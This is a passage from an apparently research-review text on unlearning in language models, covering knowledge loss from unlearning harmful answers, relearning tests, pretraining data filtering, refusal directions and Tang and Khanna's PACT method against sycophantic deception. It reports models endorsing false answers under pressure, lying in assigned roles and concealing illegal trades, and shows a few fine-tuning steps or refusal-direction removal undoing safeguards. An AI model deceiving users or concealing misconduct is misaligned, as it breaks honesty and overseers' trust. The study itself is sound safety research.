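| Ascent with a KL retain loss | 75.2% | 51.6% |
| NPO with retain training | 31.7% | 53.6% |

The damage barely lowered MMLU scores. Ko and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to search for failures on less closely related subjects, and 82–89% of the replies to the prompts this search found received the lowest grade. The search kept prompts that made the model fail, so these percentages show that such failures exist but don't measure how common they are.

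These "knowledge holes" may be evidence that unlearning harmful answers can remove knowledge, including much that is harmless. Zhang and colleagues probably saw much less damage because they also trained their models on refusals and on a wider range of normal conversation. When they left out the refusals, both models answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense. Ko and colleagues' methods gave the model no suitable reply to learn, and their retain set came entirely from TruthfulQA.

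However, we can't tell from gibberish whether the model has lost the facts or merely fails to use them. Ko and colleagues tried to repair a model unlearned with Yao and colleagues' method by retraining it only on harmless questions that it had failed. When they trained it to match the original model's output probabilities on those questions, the share of harmful replies to the forget set rose from 0% to 90%. This was in effect a relearning test without any harmful examples, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to give harmful answers.

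Ordinary training on good answers to the harmless questions raised the harmful share to only 10%. Yet it repaired the replies to questions near the forget set just as well, raising their average grade from 3.5 to 7.5, compared with 7.3 for the original model. A model can therefore regain its ability to discuss a subject without regaining most of its tendency to give harmful answers about it. Matching the original model's probabilities may have brought back the harmful answers because it moved the whole model back toward its earlier state.

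Adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again gave erratic results. Over three rounds, the share of answers to nearby questions that received the lowest grades went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. The search found new failures after each round.

### Replies that claim ignorance

An unlearned model may also claim not to know something and then help anyway. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a reply, which still includes usable suggestions, but doesn't measure how often this happens. The paper's main safety metric could miss these replies, because it counts an attack as failed if the reply contains a phrase typical of a refusal.

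One unlearning method first identifies the weights that matter most for ordinary instructions. It then locks 80% of the weights in the chosen MLP layers and applies gradient ascent to the rest. Most attacks rarely succeeded afterward. But in a test that omitted the system prompt and varied only how tokens were sampled, Llama 2 still failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests, down from 92% before unlearning.

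Counting refusal phrases can also overcount harmful answers, since nonsense without a refusal phrase would count as one. Even so, 71% is hard to reconcile with the claim that unlearning had effectively removed the harmful knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful content may remain. Researchers who want to know what information a model can still provide need to grade the information in its replies, regardless of any statements there about what the model knows.

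### A comparison with models that never learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, provide the control that most relearning tests lack by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents that appeared to contain hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8–9% of the documents. The models' general abilities did not noticeably decline.

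The WMDP biology questions were a flawed measure of what these models knew, because choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right. Three other language models each guessed the right answer to 405 questions, nearly a third of the total, when shown only the answer options. On the remaining questions, accuracy was 43.2% without filtering and 34.7% with the stricter filter. When O'Brien and colleagues had the models score each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

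O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to a model trained on the unfiltered data. It suppressed hazardous biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after the same fine-tuning. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology text much better than the models with circuit breaking did. This is strong evidence that circuit breaking left the knowledge in the parameters. Circuit breaking was also one of the methods that produced the ripple effect, although O'Brien and colleagues used it on biology text instead of answers to harmful requests.

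Researchers need to run the same comparison on Safe Unlearning to know what it removes. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) runs part of this test by measuring WMDP accuracy again after retraining. To test harmful answers in general, researchers would need to retrain the model on harmless text, then grade both whether it answers and how accurate its answers are.

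### Whether removing knowledge changes willingness

The filtered models are also an example of the reverse case, in which a model lacks the knowledge but has not been trained to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 hazardous-biology questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. Lacking the knowledge had not made the filtered models less ready to use the information when it was provided.

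Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. The experiment confirms that a user or a search tool can supply knowledge a model lacks. A company running its own model might want this, because it could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. The experiment doesn't show whether a chat assistant would help or refuse, because these models had no chat training and the questions were multiple-choice.

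Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, measured hazardous knowledge and refusal in the same models. They modified RMU so that a developer can choose the direction in which training moves the hidden states on hazardous text. If $h_0$ is the original state and $w$ is a direction of length 1, the new target is either

$$h_0 + c\,w \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_0 - c\,\langle h_0, w\rangle\, w.$$

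The first target adds the direction $w$, and the second removes some or all of it, depending on $c$. Dang and colleagues used a direction associated with refusal and, for comparison, a random one. The forget set contained biology and computer-security text in every case. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Change on hazardous text | WMDP | MMLU | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
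|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 98.1% |
| Random direction added | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% | – |
| Refusal added | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100% | – |
| Refusal removed | 38.4% | 55.1% | – | 1.9% |

Adding a random direction lowered the knowledge score by about 25 points and barely changed refusals. Adding the refusal direction had a similar effect on knowledge but made the model refuse every harmless request in the test. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the knowledge score, but the model then refused almost no harmful requests. So a model can score worse on hazardous knowledge while being more willing to help with harmful requests.

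The dashes mark combinations that Dang and colleagues did not report, including the most useful one for this question: how the model with the random direction responds to harmful requests. There is a mathematical reason to expect little change. In a space of $d$ dimensions, they prove that a random direction $u$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\langle u, w\rangle| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

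for any fixed direction $w$, as long as $\epsilon$ is not too small. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and the refusal direction is between −0.05 and 0.05 with a probability of at least 98.8%. But training changes weights that many inputs share, so the geometry alone doesn't guarantee that refusal stays the same.

Dang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a reply not counted as a refusal may still be useless. They also acknowledge that their methods may only mask the hazardous knowledge. The results therefore show that measured knowledge and refusal can change independently, but they do not show that a model can lose the facts themselves without any change in its willingness to answer.

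Filtering training data for harmful behavior has been less successful than filtering it for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small chat models from an earlier project, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to push into harmful behavior with harmful examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep out precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas a tendency to comply needs no particular facts and can emerge from almost any text. A model may even need some exposure to harmful behavior to learn to resist it. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters each, so the results don't establish whether the same is true of larger models.

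## Behaviors that are unwanted only in some contexts

A forget set of harmful pairs suits behavior that is always wrong, but much bad behavior is wrong only in some contexts. For example, an assistant should keep quiet about a surprise party but not about a drug's side effects. In such cases, unlearning has to preserve the model's knowledge and remove only its tendency to misuse it.

Tang and Khanna studied this problem using deception, which they define as a model asserting something it does not hold true. They used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (R1 for short) and QwQ-32B. Both write out a reasoning trace before they answer.

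### A forget set made from two contexts

Each item in Tang and Khanna's forget set is one question in two contexts. In the pressured context, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) tells the model that its main goal is to keep the user happy by agreeing, and the user suggests a wrong answer. In the neutral context, the model sees only the question. They kept an item only if the model answered correctly in the neutral context and endorsed the wrong answer under pressure. For example, R1 correctly answered in the neutral context that the Japanese bombed Darwin in February 1942, but under pressure it endorsed a user's guess of Sydney.

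A smaller group of items came from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. In these items, the system prompt gives the model a role with a reason to lie, such as handling public relations for the maker of OxyContin.

Among the candidate items about pleasing the user, 17.6% passed the filter for R1 and 36.5% for QwQ. The change in the model's own answer served as the label, so nobody had to label the answers by hand. But the forget set consists of one model's lapses, so a developer has to build a new set for each model.

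The filter doesn't fully establish that the model knew the truth. When Tang and Khanna asked the test questions again in the neutral context, R1 gave mostly correct answers to only 46.7% of them, and QwQ to 70.3%. To allow for this, they didn't count a false claim as deception if the same model also made it without pressure. The scores come from a string matcher and an audit of its results by Claude, Anthropic's model, and no human checked the audit.

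### Why the usual losses fail

NPO trains the model away from the deceptive answer. It lowered the deception rate from 50.4% to 25.0% on R1 and from 66.6% to 2.5% on QwQ, but QwQ mostly kept flattering users. In 20 of the 25 audited answers, it dropped only the false claim and still told users, for example, how close their intuition was. It answered 22.4% of questions correctly under pressure, compared with 72.7% in the neutral context. NPO lowers the probability of one answer without determining what replaces it, the same weakness that lets a harmful paraphrase gain probability.

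NPO's settings also explain part of this result. The loss depends on the probability of the whole response, and these responses ran to about 500 tokens. NPO therefore stopped lowering the probability once it had fallen by an average of about 15% per token, which took at most 50 of the 500 training steps. Tang and Khanna adjusted the loss to keep lowering it for longer. With the best setting for QwQ, deception fell to 0.3% and correct answers under pressure rose to 54.2%, but the same setting ruined R1, which produced fluent text about correcting its earlier corrections.

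DPO with the neutral answer as the preferred response reduced deception to 2.5% in R1 and 5.5% in QwQ. It also lowered R1's MMLU accuracy by 5.7 points and QwQ's accuracy on neutral questions by 6.7 points.

A more direct approach is to train the model to give its neutral answer under pressure. Let $x$ be the question, $c^+$ the pressured context, and $t$ and $y$ the reasoning trace and answer that the original model produced in the neutral context. The loss is

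$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(t, y \mid x, c^+)\big]$$

Tang and Khanna call this counterfactual distillation. It specifies what should replace the deceptive answer, and it cut deception to 2.5% on R1 and 0.7% on QwQ. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely fell.

However, the original model wrote the trace $t$ without seeing the system prompt, so the trace never mentions it. Training on such traces teaches the model to reason as if the system prompt weren't there. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The table shows its effects and the results for PACT, their own method. The instructions column gives the share of harmless formatting rules in the system prompt that the model followed.

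| Model | Training | Deception | Secrets kept, of 30 | Instructions followed | Traces mentioning the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | None | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| | NPO | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% | 76% |
| | Copying the neutral answer | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% | 14% |
| | PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% | 97.8% |
| QwQ | None | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| | NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| | Copying the neutral answer | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
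| | PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |

In the secret-keeping test, the system prompt gave the model a role and a secret to keep from the user, such as a surprise party or a door code. After counterfactual distillation, the models usually dropped the role, answered as an outside assistant and listed the secret among the possibilities. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. MMLU and GSM8K could not detect these changes because their questions have no system prompt.

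The damage was fairly specific. The models could still play characters, bluff in games and argue an assigned side in a debate about as well as before. Tang and Khanna also tested one possible cause. Some MASK items had facts in the system prompt that were missing from the neutral context, which might have taught the models to ignore information in system prompts. On a smaller set of ten secrets, both models kept all ten before unlearning and three after unlearning with these items included. Without the items, QwQ kept four and R1 kept six, so the items explain at most part of the loss.

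### How PACT keeps the context

PACT (pressure-aware counterfactual training) keeps the neutral answer as its target but adds a short passage $a$ at the start of the trace. The passage notes that the system prompt asks for agreement and that the user has suggested a certain answer, and then resolves to work the question out on its merits. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{PACT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(a, t, y \mid x, c^+)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r \mid s, u)\big]$$

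The retain term, weighted by $\lambda = 1$, covers harmless uses of the system prompt. Here $s$ is a system prompt, $u$ is a user's message and $r$ is the original model's response. The retain set started from 390 harmless system prompts, which contained formatting rules, personas or requests to keep a secret. The original model produced all the target text except the added passage, which comes from a few fixed templates.

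PACT reduced deception from 50.4% to 2.5% on R1 and from 66.6% to 1.0% on QwQ. Accuracy under pressure was practically the same as in the neutral context, at 49.2% for R1 and about 73% for QwQ. PACT also preserved most of what counterfactual distillation had destroyed. The test used different formatting rules from the retain set, so the model had not merely memorized the rules.

Most of the practical benefit seems to come from the retain set. With the retain set but without the added passage, the models kept 24 and 26 of the 30 secrets and followed instructions as well as before, while R1 deceived in 4.2% of cases and QwQ in none. With the passage but without the retain set, they kept only 6 and 9 secrets. The added passage mainly restored mentions of the user in the reasoning trace, which rose from 15% to 97.8% on R1 and from 40% to 99.4% on QwQ.

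That last improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a trace counted as mentioning the user if it contained the word "user", and the passage that PACT adds for flattery is about what the user believes. Tang and Khanna did not test whether the new traces are as informative as the old ones, which would matter to a developer who monitors traces for signs of pressure.

PACT also made the models less willing to accept a correct suggestion. On questions they could not answer on their own, QwQ's agreement with a user who was right fell from 82% to 30%, and R1's from 81% to 25%. The benefit is that their acceptance of false suggestions on these questions also fell, from 58% to 4% for QwQ and from 45% to 2% for R1. A model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a correct suggestion from a false one. The drop is harder to defend on questions R1 could answer, where its agreement with a correct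 user still fell from 96% to 77%.

The main results are almost entirely about flattery on trivia questions when the system prompt demands it. Tang and Khanna tested for effects beyond this setting only with counterfactual distillation, which uses the same answers as PACT. When there was no system prompt and the user suggested a wrong answer, deception fell from 16.9% to 3.9% on R1 and from 8.8% to zero on QwQ. On new MASK questions that gave the model a role with a reason to lie, the rate of lying only halved. In a simulation of insider trading, the training lowered the rate of illegal trades, but when the models did trade illegally, they concealed it as often as before.

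### How easily the deception returns

Ten steps of retraining on deceptive answers largely undid PACT. The table gives the share of test questions on which the string matcher found a false claim. These figures are somewhat higher than the audited ones.

| | QwQ | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| PACT | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| After ten pairs from the forget set | 59.3% | 78.6% |
| After ten pairs on unseen questions | 71.8% | 77.7% |

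For QwQ, only three of the ten pairs from the forget set involved flattery, and retraining on ten flattery pairs raised the rate to 75.1%. Harmless retraining undid much less of the unlearning. After 100 steps on honest answers to related questions, the models trained by counterfactual distillation still made false claims on only 2.2% and 5.8% of questions.

Training on deceptive pairs should quickly undo the earlier training. The gradients for the deceptive and honest answers to the same question point in roughly opposite directions, so each step that makes the deceptive answer more likely makes the honest one less likely. The same would be true of a model that had never been deceptive.

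As a control, Tang and Khanna therefore trained the original models on the same ten pairs and looked only at questions on which those models had resisted the pressure before training. After training, QwQ made false claims on 44% of these questions and R1 on 31%. Deception returned at much higher rates in the unlearned models, which suggests that they had kept something that made relearning easier.

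The control doesn't prove this, because it covers only the questions that the original model had resisted, which are probably the hardest ones for inducing deception. The unlearned models' rates cover all the test questions, including many on which the original model readily gave in. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both models.

The figures also suggest that some of the deception after retraining was new. After retraining on ten pairs from the forget set, R1 made false claims on 78.6% of the questions, compared with 63.1% for the original model. Even if all the original false claims returned, the retrained model must also have made false claims on about two in five of the questions where the original had not, and where there was little deception to restore. The retrained models probably kept some of the disposition and learned some of it again, in unknown proportions.

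Tang and Khanna also examined hidden states after counterfactual distillation, which avoids teaching the model anything. In an early layer, the direction that distinguishes pressured from neutral prompts had barely changed. In layer 56 of 64, the hidden states for pressured prompts had moved to the opposite side along that direction. Apparently the trained model still detected pressure but corrected for it in late layers, and a few training steps could cancel that correction. But a model that uses its system prompt properly should also detect pressure, so this is weak evidence that the tendency to deceive survived. A probe trained to predict which questions would make the original model give in did little better than chance, so it could not show whether the tendency remained.

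Developers can make the training harder to reverse by simulating the attack. At each step, Tang and Khanna retrained a temporary copy of the model on a deceptive answer for 16 steps, then updated the real model so that the copy would still answer honestly. Adding this to counterfactual distillation kept false claims to 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on R1 after retraining on ten pairs from the forget set. It took ten times as much computation per step and made context blindness worse, with only 7% and 4% of traces mentioning the user. It also failed on QwQ after 25 pairs, and on both models when the attacker tripled the learning rate. Tang and Khanna have not yet combined it with PACT.

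### Unlearning a side effect in advance

Whether a model shows a behavior can also depend on later training. *Behavioral Couplings* describes an experiment with Ducky, a fictitious character who explains science like a cheerful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about Ducky, mixed with ordinary web text. At that point the model never discouraged friendships. They then trained it only to explain science in the rubber-duck style, and it began telling users to let their friends go. Two other characters gave similar results, and the behavior left out of the later training appeared in 49–93% of responses to relevant questions.

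When the researchers applied NPO to the second behavior beforehand, it stayed at 0% for all three characters, while the first behavior still appeared in 98–100% of responses. The unlearning took just 50 updates and 1,000 examples of the unwanted behavior.

The researchers could make those examples only because they already knew what to look for, and they call the result a proof of principle. In practice, such a link would be hard to find, because training on a similar but different style or interest brought out the unwanted behavior in at most 10% of responses. Links can also form between behaviors that never appear in the same document. When a separate set of documents paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training the model only on the rubber-duck style led it to recommend whisky in 64% of responses.

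Prompting is an easier way to look for these links than training the model on one behavior after another. Telling the model to act like a rubber duck, with no further training, made it discourage friendships in about 45% of responses, though a tester would still have to think to ask about friendships.

*Behavioral Couplings* measures only how often the two behaviors appear after unlearning, so it doesn't show whether the model can still give the same advice when it is appropriate. For example, someone may need to hear that they should end an abusive friendship. The experiment used NPO without a retain set, which does nothing to preserve such advice.

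### Whether a model needs to know about toxicity

The argument for keeping a model's knowledge of bad behavior is that the model uses this knowledge to avoid behaving badly. A model that moderates comments has to recognize insults, and so does a model that is supposed to be polite, because some slurs look harmless to anyone who doesn't know them. Removing what a model knows about toxicity could make it worse at both tasks.

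It may not be possible to remove that knowledge after pretraining anyway. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further pretraining made models less likely to produce toxic text spontaneously, but they could still produce it when prompted. The paper raises the question of whether a model can ever fully forget toxic training data. A developer can instead filter out toxic text before pretraining, and two sets of experiments have measured the drawbacks of doing so.

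Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4, a large collection of web text. One type of filter removed every document whose toxicity score from Perspective exceeded a threshold, and an "inverse" filter removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and separately measured how much toxic text it generated. The changes below are relative to the model trained on unfiltered data.

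| Filter | Data kept | Identifying toxicity | Generating toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity, but the loss was small compared with the drop in toxic output. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on one set of hate speech written to fool classifiers. Knowledge of toxicity seems to matter most for the harder cases.

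The strictest filter also removed nearly 40% of the data, which could have made the model worse at everything. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for question answering, where scores fell by an average of 2.7%. Data loss is a less convincing explanation for the toxicity identification results, because a quality filter removed more than half the data and improved those results by 1.8%.

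Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers use pretraining to teach models to identify toxicity and later methods to stop them from generating it. The table supports this recommendation only if those later methods work well. A developer could also train a separate classifier on unfiltered text and filter the data for the main model. The results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning taught every model something about toxicity, which may have narrowed the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Longpre and colleagues also did not repeat the training runs, because of the expense.

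Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, go further and argue for adding toxic text. They start from the finding that DPO bypasses a model's toxic mechanisms without removing them. If the knowledge is going to survive, they reason, it may as well be clear enough for later training to control. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept $i$ as

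$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. High entanglement means that pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs something else. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

To test whether this helps in a language model, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts. Probes for toxicity became slightly more accurate. The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic with DPO and with steering, which shifts the output of selected attention heads away from a toxicity direction while the model runs. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary text means more damage.

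| Detoxification | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
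| | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model that had seen 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but was less toxic after both were detoxified. The DPO result is the most persuasive because the improvement is large on both tests and the two models have nearly the same loss. The advantage under steering is less consistent, since the same strength of steering does more damage to the model trained on 4chan. With medium steering, that model has a loss of 2.85, similar to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. In that comparison, the model trained on 4chan is much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

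The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan text made up 10% of the data, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Their models had about 1 billion parameters and scored only 31–33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the best share for a large model could be quite different. Releasing such a model's weights is also risky, because anyone can then leave the steering off and get a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

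The case for keeping knowledge is strongest where recognizing a behavior takes much the same knowledge as producing it, as with insults. It is much weaker for dangerous procedures, because a model can recognize a request for a nerve agent without knowing how to make one. This fits the findings that O'Brien and colleagues' filter for hazardous biology removed knowledge with little downside, while a model trained on data without toxic text was easier to push into harmful behavior.
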